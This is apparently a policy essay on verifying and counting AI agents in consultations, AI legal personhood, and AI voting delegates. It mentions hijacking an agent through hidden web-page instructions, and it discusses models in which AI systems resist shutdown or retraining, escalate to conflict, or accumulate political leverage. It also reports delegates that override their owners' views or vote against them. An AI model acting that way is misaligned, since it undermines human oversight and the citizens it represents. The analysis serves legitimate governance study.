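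Delegation is also vulnerable to puppeteers, and may make their work easier. Puppeteers on Idena had to get people back for a test every few weeks, whereas a person could sign a year's delegation in a minute. If World ID credentials sell for $30, as some reports allege, responses from 88 apparently separate people would cost $2,640. The council could reduce this risk by accepting only delegations that name the consultation and expire when it closes.

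### What the existing schemes prove

The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 are mainly a tool for investigators. Suppose a scammer's agent creates dozens of others, run by different companies, to make phone calls. Each ID contains a link to the agent that created it, so the police can follow the links from one call to the original agent and then to the scammer. But the scammer could prevent this by copying his instructions into new chats by hand, or by running the agents on his own computer.

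Payment companies are developing ways to show that a user approved a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed "mandates". *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the shop first signs the details of the order. The software then puts a digital fingerprint of that order in both a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a £540 television instead of a £540 dishwasher, the fingerprints won't match and the payment will fail. Either the user or a trusted company that provides the agent can sign the mandates. If the company signs, the shop has to trust it to report the user's wishes accurately.

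Valid signatures can't show that the purchase was a good idea. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate was trustworthy. If fake reviews persuade an agent to choose a poor dishwasher, every later check will still confirm that the user authorised the purchase.

The separate messages also have to agree with one another. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined four protocols, including AP2 and one from OpenAI and Stripe, and found that security depends on keeping the authorisation, payment and service consistent across everyone involved, not just on checking each message by itself. For example, a shop could send goods twice if it confirms that a payment is genuine but doesn't check whether it has already delivered something for that payment.

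World's AgentKit is the closest of these schemes to what the consultation needs. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that people with a verified World ID can delegate it to an agent, which can then prove that it acts for a unique human. AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay websites. Charging for each request discourages some spam, but Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* notes that one person can open hundreds of digital wallets and pay from each. With AgentKit, a site can trace all of a person's agents to the same anonymous human and apply a single limit to them.

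World first offered developers a trial version of AgentKit and has since opened it to individuals, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. In October 2026, World also launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

Blockchain registries let anyone create an entry for an agent and control it with a private key. According to Base's developer guide *Agent registration*, other agents can then find the agent, check that a message came from it and look up its record. The best-known design is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with separate registries for identity, reputation and outside validation. An entry shows that the same key is still in control, but it doesn't have to name a human, and one person can create many entries.

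Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for agents had been finalized. This may understate adoption, since developers often use draft standards, but few of the 20 industry projects in the study explicitly used ERC-8004. There are also several rival registries. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, complain that many registries let agents advertise unverified abilities, though all three are promoting a registry of their own.

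| Scheme | What a valid check shows | Does it count people? | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens | This login authorised this agent | Only if everyone has one login | Research proposal based on common login standards |
| Agent IDs | Which instance acted and what created it | No | Research proposal |
| Payment mandates | The user, or the agent's provider, approved this order | No | Google has published a specification, and rivals have their own |
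| AgentKit | A World ID holder delegated to this agent | Yes, among World ID holders | Available to developers and individuals |
| Blockchain registries | This key controls this agent's record | No | Mostly draft standards |

Official standards are further behind. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their powers, record their actions and link those actions to a human's permission, in a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST received more than 600 responses, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project to demonstrate solutions was still at the planning stage in November. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also discussed agents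 in several sessions at its latest meeting. Flanagan, who attended, observed in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that most of the problems were familiar, such as delegation and privacy, but now arose at greater speed and scale.

### Enforcement across organisations

NIST's draft covers agents inside businesses and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. That is a reasonable start, but consultations and online debates have to deal with outside agents from the beginning.

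In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder by distinguishing three settings according to how far the agents are under a common authority. An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims department can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace where several companies have agreed on rules, each company controls only its own agents and relies on the others to keep the agreement. On the open internet there may be no agreement, and the available controls depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

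A cancelled delegation is harder to block in a more open system. The insurer can make all its systems reject a cancelled token at once. A marketplace can require its members to check for cancellations and expel those who don't. On the open internet, a website can ignore the cancellation, so the woman's agent may still post in her name after she has withdrawn its authority.

Ramil and colleagues designed their framework for open systems that have no trusted intermediary. They argue that checking an agent's behaviour against its declared code would expose an operator who secretly swapped the model. Their framework gives agents new cryptographic identities but lets people keep using existing logins. A man with 88 logins might therefore pass as 88 owners unless the platform also checked that each login belonged to a different person.

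### Reputation when an agent can start again

Markets often work even when traders don't know each other's legal identities, because a trader with a good reputation doesn't want to lose it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models what happens when an agent can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. In the model, agents with better ratings and longer track records attract more business. At any moment, an agent can continue honestly or take what customers have entrusted to it and start again.

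In simplified form, cheating pays if

*G* > *R* + *k* + *S*,

where *G* is the immediate gain, *R* is the income lost while rebuilding a reputation, *k* is the direct cost of starting again and *S* is any deposit that the market confiscates.

Suppose a booking agent earns its operator £100 a month and holds £1,000 of customers' money. The operator could take the money, register a new agent for £1 and lose six months' income while the new agent attracted customers. Cheating would bring in £1,000 and cost £601. A £500 deposit, forfeited if the operator cheats, would raise the cost to £1,101, which is enough to keep the operator honest.

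But a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat. If the agent became popular enough to earn £200 a month and hold £3,000, cheating would cost it £1,701 even with the deposit. That is less than the £3,000 it holds, so cheating would be profitable again. The market could demand a larger deposit, but Gatta and colleagues point out that this also makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort an honest agent makes.

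Principal binding deals with this more directly, because the operator's record would follow her to every new agent. If customers then avoided her permanently, she would lose £200 every month instead of for only six months, and cheating would become unprofitable after little more than a year. Binding would also help with fake ratings, which Gatta and colleagues leave out of their model. An operator with 88 agents can have them praise one another, but a market that linked the agents to their shared principal could ignore those reviews.

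### Cases where the link breaks down

A chain of tokens can be valid and still end at a shell company with no staff or assets. GLEIF, the organisation behind a global system of company identifiers, wants agents to carry verifiable proof of who sent them (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). That would help a supplier check that an agent comes from a well-known manufacturer, but it would do little against a man who sets up 88 companies, which would cost him £4,400 if each cost £50 to register. People running a consultation can avoid the problem by reading companies' arguments but counting only humans, even though the law treats companies as persons for many purposes. Market operators have to protect customers some other way, such as by asking for a deposit or for a named human who is responsible for the agent, though a shell company might pay someone poor to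 be that human.

A stolen token is less dangerous if it works only with the agent's private key. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) lists this protection among AP2's features, along with signatures and expiry times. A thief then has to steal the key as well or take control of the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions on a web page that it reads. If he succeeds, every check will pass. The woman buying a dishwasher could lose at most £700, and only before Friday. In a consultation she could lose her only response, so the council should send her a receipt and let her replace a response she didn't authorise. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that an innocent person might also be blamed for actions taken with a stolen ID, and that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

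An AI agent can keep working after its owner dies, because the death doesn't change the cryptographic signature that authorizes it. In many legal systems, a human agent's authority ends when the principal dies, or when the agent learns of the death, and the executor takes over the dead person's affairs. Software can follow the same rule only if someone reports the death to the system. A government could cancel the tokens of everyone in its register of deaths, but it couldn't cancel anonymous credentials without knowing whose they are.

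The alternative is to make people renew their credentials in person. If 1% of holders die each year and credentials last ten years, about 5% of credentials will belong to dead people at any time. Among a million credentials that is 50,000, more than the roughly 40,000 votes needed to overturn a 52% majority. Yearly renewal would cut the number to about 5,000. The agent must not be able to renew on its owner's behalf, or it could keep voting indefinitely after the owner dies.

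If the principal lives abroad, a signature is just as easy to check but may be much less useful. A cheated seller could learn the buyer's name immediately but spend years trying to sue him in a foreign court. For large sums, a deposit held in the seller's country would protect the seller better than knowing the buyer's name. In a consultation, a real person with a single credential may have no connection to the town, so the council needs separate proof that the person is eligible. Eligibility shouldn't depend on where the agent runs or where its owner is that day, because a resident on holiday still has a say and many countries let citizens abroad vote.

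Unregistered agents are the most common kind, and may remain so. In *Know Your Agent*, a guide for public services, Loosemore (2026) warns that many agents will use a customer's ordinary browser or app, where a service may not be able to tell them from the customer. He recommends checking the signatures and permissions of agents that declare themselves. For all users, he recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes.

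The same approach works for counting. If the council requires a credential for every response it counts, it doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent typed the response, and owners gain nothing by leaving their agents undeclared. If it required credentials only from declared agents, anyone who wanted extra responses would tell their agents to pose as people. Requiring a credential for every response would exclude people who don't have one, so the council would still need to offer them another way to respond, such as at a library.

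### Accountability and surveillance

Linking an agent to its owner makes the owner answerable, but it can also reveal what the owner does. The agent that bought the dishwasher requested 3,000 web pages. If each request carried the woman's identity, the record would show every shop she considered and what she was willing to pay. An agent that also handled her medical appointments and letters to officials would leave a far more intimate record.

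South and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal creates this risk, because the identity provider takes part in each login and could follow a person's agents from one service to another. Using a separate pseudonym for each service wouldn't prevent this. The researchers suggest that people could instead keep signed credentials themselves and reveal only the fact a service needs, such as that they live in the town. Developers would have to do more work to support cancelling and renewing these credentials on a large scale. Checking for cancelled tokens can also reveal people's activity to the provider if every check goes through it, though the provider could avoid this by publishing a list for services to download.

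Some harms can be put right only if the agent's owner can be identified. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. How well this protected owners would depend on who could request an identity and what they would have to show. A government might identify its critics by ordering the intermediary to name them, and hackers might steal all the identities it holds. Dividing the information between two organisations, so that neither could identify anyone alone, would reduce both risks.

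The case for identification is strongest where an agent can do serious damage. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended IDs mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people, and thought that agents without IDs should still be able to use online services. Requiring IDs for every agent could force people who run their own agents to switch to a large company's, and could deter someone from using an agent to report wrongdoing at work. An agent should be able to read a web page without identification, and the organizers of a consultation need to know only that each response comes from an eligible person they haven't already counted.

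A lasting agent ID would also make agents easier for outsiders to target. Chan and colleagues warned that advertisers could single out particular agents and try to influence their recommendations, and that political campaigns could use agents to sway how their owners voted. Using a different pseudonym on each service would make this harder, but an agent that spent years on the same forum would still reveal a good deal about its owner, even if nobody knew her name.

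## Companies, AI agents and the legal right to take part in politics

The law treats companies as persons, but a council can reasonably refuse to count them in a consultation. A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. These economic capacities are separate from political standing, which is a set of rights such as voting, donating, lobbying and speaking on public questions.

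Many people and organisations can make enforceable contracts without having full political rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote, and of foreign companies that have no right to free speech when they operate abroad.

| | Can own, contract and sue | Can spend money on the election | Can vote |
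|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Foreign student on a visa | Yes | No | No |
| American company | Yes | Yes, but not by giving to candidates | No |
| AI agent | Only on a principal's behalf | Only on a principal's behalf | No |

### Places where companies vote

The City of London, the capital's old financial district, lets companies appoint voters in local elections. Under the *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, a firm can appoint one voter if it has up to five workers, one more for each further five workers up to 50, and one for every 50 after that, so a firm with 1,000 workers gets 29. The City had 13,748 employee voters and 6,475 resident voters in 2023/24, according to City Matters' *Central London residents warn against giving them less of a say*, so employee voters made up 68% of the electorate.

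The formula favours small firms. The same 1,000 workers would have 200 voters if they worked for 200 firms of five, but each firm would need staff and premises in one of the most expensive districts in the world. According to BBC's *The City*, a firm with several offices can appoint voters for each of them only if the offices are not physically linked. If "workforce" means people, as Parliament presumably assumed in 2002, a company run by AI agents couldn't gain voters by adding more agents.

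Newark, a city in Delaware, had a simpler rule that was easier to exploit. Since the 1960s, the city had given out-of-town property owners a vote in elections that involved tax increases (Delmarva Public Media, *Newark Could Consider Law Barring Some from Voting Twice*, 2018). On 19 June 2018, voters approved the city's request to borrow $27.6 million for a stormwater pond, a park and other projects. Corporations and limited liability companies (LLCs) that owned property in Newark could vote in that referendum, and each entity had one vote (Shannon, *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*, 2019). A property manager with 31 parcels of land was the agent of 31 LLCs and legally voted 31 times (Delaware Public Media, *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections*).

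If a single LLC had owned all 31 parcels, the manager would have had one vote for the same land. Landlords often put each building in its own company so that a lawsuit over one doesn't threaten the others, and in Newark this also gave them extra votes.

Requiring companies to own land at least limited the number of company votes. If a town gave a vote to any registered company, one person could get 2,000 votes by registering 2,000 companies, which would cost £100,000 at a fee of £50 each. This would be a Sybil attack in which every identity was legally genuine. Running 2,000 companies takes a lot of paperwork, but AI agents could do most of it.

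Delaware's *House Bill 109* (2019) ended company voting in Newark's borrowing referendums in July 2019 and limited people who qualified as both voters and property owners to one vote each. Companies can still vote elsewhere in the state. The League of Women Voters of Delaware (2019) had a lawyer review every town charter and was surprised to learn that many municipalities allowed company voting. Spotlight Delaware names five small towns where artificial entities, such as companies, can vote for mayor or council.

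One of them, Fenwick Island, lets each person vote only once, whether as a resident or for a company. That rule would have cut the Newark manager's 31 votes to one. But the owner of 31 companies might still be able to send 31 friends to vote, unless the town also checked who controlled each company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that votes for fictional persons would give the individuals in charge of them several votes.

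### Political spending by companies

American companies can't vote in federal elections, but they have great freedom to spend money on them. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what a company spends on its own political advertising, as long as the company acts independently of candidates. Companies can also hire lobbyists and give unlimited sums to "super PACs", groups that campaign independently. They can't give company money directly to candidates for federal office, and foreign companies may not spend on American elections at all.

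An American company run by AI agents could do everything in politics that other American companies can. Its agents could choose which candidates to support, write the advertisements, buy the airtime and brief human lobbyists. The law treats the spending as the company's, no matter who or what made the decision. Federal rules bar foreign nationals from taking part in such decisions, but an AI model is not a foreign national.

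The law is less clear if no human owns the company. The Court defended companies' speech partly by describing them as associations of citizens, a description that would fit poorly if a company had no people in it. But the Court also relied on the public's interest in hearing arguments whatever their source, and that reasoning would apply equally to an ownerless company.

Dividing a company doesn't increase this kind of influence, just as it doesn't under one vote per share. But splitting the money among the resulting companies can hide its source and get around legal limits on donations per company.

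### The legal status of AI agents

An AI agent has no economic capacity of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts for humans, so they don't need to be legal persons to take part in commerce. The rights under those contracts belong to the principal. In Filan's podcast episode *44* (2025), Salib explains that an agent that tries to trade for itself has no legal recourse if the other side breaks the agreement, and that an AI company that empties its agent's digital wallet has only taken its own money.

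Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee among four states that have passed such laws, out of twelve where legislators have introduced them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved such a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026.

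*Utah HB 249* forbids any government body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, among other things. The list is odd because the law is also connected with a separate dispute over whether rivers and other parts of nature should have rights. Utah defines personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so an AI system there can't even have the status of a company.

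Supporters of these laws mostly want to keep humans responsible for what AI does. The Regulatory Review reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the sponsor also said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one accident. It objects more strongly to bills that also declare AI incapable of consciousness, such as Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, arguing that legislators can't settle a scientific question by voting on it. The Regulatory Review would accept a ban on personhood that expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it, but none of the laws has such a clause.

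These statutes change little in politics for now, since no AI system could vote or donate in its own name even without them. They also don't appear to stop agents from running a company, because the company, not the agent, would be the legal person.

### Bayern's company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that this gap could let software act almost as a legal person. American law leaves LLCs largely free to set their own rules in an operating agreement. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern points out that such an agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. For example, it could state that the company will sign whatever contracts a particular program selects.

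A person would set up an LLC with an agreement of this kind, transfer some money to it and then resign as its only member. The company would still own the money and could still sign contracts and sue, but only the program would decide what the company did.

The law can require a company without members to close, but Bayern describes a way to satisfy such a rule without human members. A person sets up two LLCs controlled by the same software, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both.

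*From Slaves to Synths?* objects to treating an AI system like a company, because companies are groups of humans and their decisions ultimately trace back to people. Punishing an AI that has legal personality might therefore achieve nothing, since nobody would feel the punishment. The argument is a good reason for a legislature to close Bayern's loophole, but it doesn't show that the loophole is already closed.

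Closing it might not achieve much. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern notes that everyone accepts LLCs with one member, so one cooperative human is enough to authorise the software. That person could sign a contract never to change the agreement. A company could then meet a legal requirement to have a human member even if that member had no power over it. To keep a human in control, the law would also have to protect that person's right to overrule the software.

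States would keep some control even over AI systems that had rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) examines how courts balance competing rights and finds no substantive legal obstacle to switching off an AI system that is a legal person. The state would have to follow a fair procedure first.

### The case for limited economic rights

Salib and Goldstein would go further and deliberately give some future AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, in order to keep humans safe. They have in mind systems that are at least as capable as people, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and could do serious damage but would not be certain to win a war against us.

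At present, an AI company's best response to such a system is to switch it off or retrain it, and the system's best response is to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each would get 40% on average. To complete the example, suppose that a surprise attack succeeds 90% of the time, that each side has 50% if both keep the peace, and that future trade would be worth another 30% to each. One side's average results are then as follows.

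| What the other side does | Peace without trade | Attack | Peace with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | 50 | 72 | 80 |
| Attacks | 8 | 40 | 8 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 72 instead of 50 if the other side keeps the peace, and 40 instead of 8 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 40, when both could have had 50 by keeping the peace. If they can trade, keeping the peace is better as long as the other side does so too. Contracts make trade possible because a cheated party can go to court. A promise not to start a war would be useless by itself, since no court would be left to enforce it.

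Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough. It would create no new wealth, and AI systems would have little reason to believe that people would keep respecting it.

Trade prevents war in this example only if it is worth more than 22 to each side, so people need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to sell even if AI is better at everything. They describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its machines. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve.

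### When wealth becomes political influence

The main danger for political voice is that AI systems with property could become very rich. Salib and Goldstein recognise that such systems might buy influence or weapons. They suggest making economic rights conditional on duties, including a ban on investing in political influence. AI systems would also have to disclose information to regulators, and penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring, even if no one had yet been harmed.

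A ban on political spending by AI systems would be hard to enforce in the United States. An AI system that owned or controlled a company could spend through it, and *Citizens United* protects the company's independent political spending. Congress could try to exclude companies under AI control, but somebody would have to prove who controlled each one, and the courts might reject the exclusion.

Some of the most effective influence also involves no political spending. Suppose an AI system owns the power stations that supply half a region's electricity, and the regional government proposes a new tax. The system could announce that it will build its next plant elsewhere, and a duty not to spend money on politics wouldn't prevent that. Human investors use this kind of leverage all the time, as do workers when they strike.

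Salib and Goldstein doubt that granting AIs rights too early would be a serious mistake, because they expect people would unite to withdraw those rights after something frightening happened. That seems plausible for an attempted takeover, but much less convincing if AI influence grows slowly. There may never be a frightening event to unite people, and many voters may by then depend on AI-owned businesses for jobs or tax revenue.

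They make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights too. One argument for such rights is that a future government could tax away the property of owners who couldn't vote. They reply that few governments do this to foreigners, because the country would lose the benefits of trading with them. On this view, being economically useful can protect those who have no vote. People who lost their economic leverage would still have a vote, but no usefulness to back it up.

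### Whether an AI system could have its own claim to vote

Companies are a poor guide to this question because a company's interests are those of its owners, workers and creditors, who can generally vote somewhere. An AI system with interests of its own might have nobody to represent it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a case for giving some AI systems a political say, using an imaginary system called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic rules affect Emma as they affect everyone else, but she can't vote, own property or make contracts. Her developer also stops her from forming political views, in case they annoy customers. If people are entitled to a political say because they have interests and must live under the rules, Emma seems entitled to one for the same reason.

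The argument doesn't apply to an AI agent just because it can carry out tasks. According to The Regulatory Review, no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. That prospect is too uncertain to justify giving agents votes now, but likely enough that the question shouldn't be dismissed.

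Someone with interests may also be owed something less than an equal vote. Children and foreign residents live under laws they can't vote on. But most children will be able to vote one day, and many foreigners can vote in another country or become citizens. Emma could do none of these, so excluding her would need a better reason.

### How copying could manufacture voters

The best reason for caution is that anyone could copy Emma. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds political control once they greatly outnumbered people. If a country with 50 million human voters gave 1,000 digital minds the vote, and that number doubled every month, digital minds would be a majority of voters after 16 months.

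AI agents don't all have to want the same things for their votes to be a problem. If they could vote, a party that trailed by 40,000 votes could create 40,001 minds that sincerely shared its views. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce supporters for any cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Requiring voters to prove they are unique wouldn't help, because each of these minds could be a separate being with interests of its own.

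One solution is for creators to share their voting power with their copies. If a digital citizen with one vote made 99 copies, each of the 100 would have a hundredth of a vote, so copying would not increase their total voting power. But a copy might live for decades and become a quite different individual, yet still have only a hundredth of a vote. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to minds that a company builds from scratch, since the company has no vote to share.

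Another form of weighting would give all digital minds together a fixed share of the votes, such as 20%. People could then outvote a united digital bloc if more than 62.5% of them agreed, however large the digital population became. Copying would still increase influence within the bloc, though, and whoever made the most copies could control the whole 20%.

Governments could instead limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. They test the fairness of such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict its use. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might limit the political power of illegal copies. This would remove a reason for making them, but it would also penalise the copies for something their creator did.

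Limits on copying would require inspections of privately owned computers, because an illegal population of AIs could run on any machine powerful enough. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI inspector could do this without destroying privacy, by reporting only whether it found a crime and then erasing its memory of everything else. People would have to trust whoever built the inspector.

All these rules treat digital minds less generously than people in some respects, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They think some privileges for existing humans could still be a defensible compromise. In one example, humans keep 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. If the total were large enough, people could be extremely rich, but they would not necessarily have the final say over much beyond their own share.

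A society could also represent digital minds without giving them equal votes. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops, and The Regulatory Review presents this as a better model than a permanent ban on personhood. A similar committee could argue for the interests of AI systems, and its influence would not grow with the number of copies of those systems. But ministers could ignore its advice, and Emma would still have no say of her own.

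## AI delegates that speak or vote for citizens

If AI systems had their own votes, anyone able to copy them could create a majority. An agent that votes on a citizen's behalf avoids this problem because it uses her one vote, so she gains nothing by running ten of them. But the vote is only really hers if the agent casts it as she would want.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) gives the simplest version of the idea. Direct democracy doesn't work in large countries because nobody has time to read every bill. Lavi would therefore give each citizen an AI delegate, trained on her opinions, moral intuitions and views about public spending, to read every bill and vote on it. Each citizen would decide how much freedom her delegate had, and could vote herself instead. Lavi assumes engineers have fixed errors and bias, and asks what else could go wrong.

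Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a more gradual route in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Their proxy would start by advising people on candidates and ballot questions. It would infer its owner's position from her past votes and conversations, and ask her when it couldn't tell. Ballots could then have hundreds of questions and offer more choices than yes or no. At present a popular proposal can fail because of a clumsy phrase, and its supporters may wait years to try again. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate, amend and pass laws as a single legislature.

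### Four degrees of delegation

These proposals combine several different jobs. Suppose a city is voting on whether to replace a row of parking spaces with a bus lane.

| Degree | What the delegate does | What the citizen does |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains that the lane would remove 40 spaces and save bus passengers six minutes | Makes up her mind and votes |
| Drafting | Turns her notes into a comment to the council | Checks the text and sends it |
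| Recommending | Suggests a yes vote and gives reasons | Accepts or rejects the suggestion |
| Deciding without asking | Votes yes | Nothing, unless she looks at the record |

A citizen could give her delegate different degrees of authority on different subjects, such as letting it decide about parking but only inform her about schools. A delegate that negotiates usually decides without asking her, because the other side's agent may require an answer within seconds.

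If she accepts every suggestion unread, the delegate is in effect making her decisions, as the AI does for the parliament that approves every draft it writes. Even a delegate that only informs her can determine her choice by mentioning the parking spaces and leaving out the six minutes.

### What makes a delegate faithful

A delegate's fidelity is how often it chooses what the citizen would choose. If a citizen and her delegate answer 50 questions separately and agree on 40, the delegate's fidelity is 80%. That number means little without a comparison. A delegate that answers yes-or-no questions at random will agree with her about half the time, and one that always picks the popular answer may do much better without using any information about her.

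An AI delegate meant to vote as a citizen would choose could follow the choice she would make today or the one she would make after reading both sides and talking it over. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. A delegate might likewise serve the citizen better by aiming at her considered view, but it would have to guess what that view would be.

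*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use this freedom. Four models either predicted how each of 100 fictional American voters would vote or estimated how well each outcome would serve that voter in the short and long term. Average support for more immigration was 59% when the models predicted votes and 92% when they gave most weight to long-term interests. By default, the models favoured more immigration. The shift towards the models' defaults was especially large for Republican and low-income voters.

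On questions where experts largely agree, the same method brought votes closer to expert opinion. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Some people might welcome that from a delegate, but the voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they would have changed their minds on reflection. The immigration result also suggests that the models partly substituted their own views. Showing someone the best opposing argument and then asking them again would be a safer way to learn their considered view.

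### How well models predict what people will choose

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a model can stand in for a particular person. They created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then compared the participants' answers with their twins' in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They calculated accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.83.

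| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A model that knew nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A model that knew 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A model that knew over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher answers than others. Compared with using only age, income, party and similar facts, adding the 500 answers improved the correlation a little but accuracy hardly at all. Correlations were lower still on political questions. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the political centre. Their answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

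The researchers in these studies deliberately asked about unfamiliar things, so a delegate that had interviewed its owner about the question at hand should do better. Perfect agreement is also too much to expect, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which twins were 72% accurate. That was 88% as accurate as people were when they answered the same questions again, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time.

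Models have done better at predicting people's choices between policies. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. He trained several models on half of the participants' choices and tested them on the other half's. The best model, which is now several generations old, predicted the chosen proposal 77% of the time, and three others managed about 70%. All of them did worse for conservatives, centrists and people without a college education.

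But the models were given only facts such as a participant's age, education, location and political leaning. If one of these Brazilians had changed her mind about privatisation, her predicted vote would have stayed the same unless she also changed how she described her politics. Such a delegate could be right 77% of the time even though its owner's preferences had no influence on the vote it cast for her. Fidelity tests should therefore include people who have changed their minds, and check whether their delegates' votes change accordingly.

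Accurate totals can hide a model's errors about individuals. Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample of 5% of the participants explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' overall popularity, and about 75% when models were used to fill out the sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in a health and nutrition survey. Researchers could calibrate models to estimate population averages, but the models could not distinguish between people with the same demographic profile. That is acceptable in an opinion poll, but an election is supposed to count each person's own choice.

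### Trials with real owners

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, then trained agents to represent them without knowing that the agents would be tested against those votes. The agents voted the same way as their owners 62% of the time. With 300 votes in all, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 68%.

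Two agents got all ten votes right. One student had told her agent to ask the ten questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him. Both methods sound sensible, but luck may have helped. If every agent had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, there would be about a 3% chance of at least two of the 30 getting a perfect score.

The following week the agents entered a mock legislature, where they could pay one another in tokens for votes while their owners could only watch. One agent sold its vote on the question its owner cared least about and spent the tokens on buying votes on the others. Its owner said he would have wanted this. Another voted against its owner on every proposal and gave no clear reason. Many paid for the votes of agents that already agreed with them. The tokens were worthless, so the trial is weak evidence about real corruption.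 But it shows that a delegate that negotiates needs to know how its owner would vote on each issue, how much she cares about it, and what she would never trade away.

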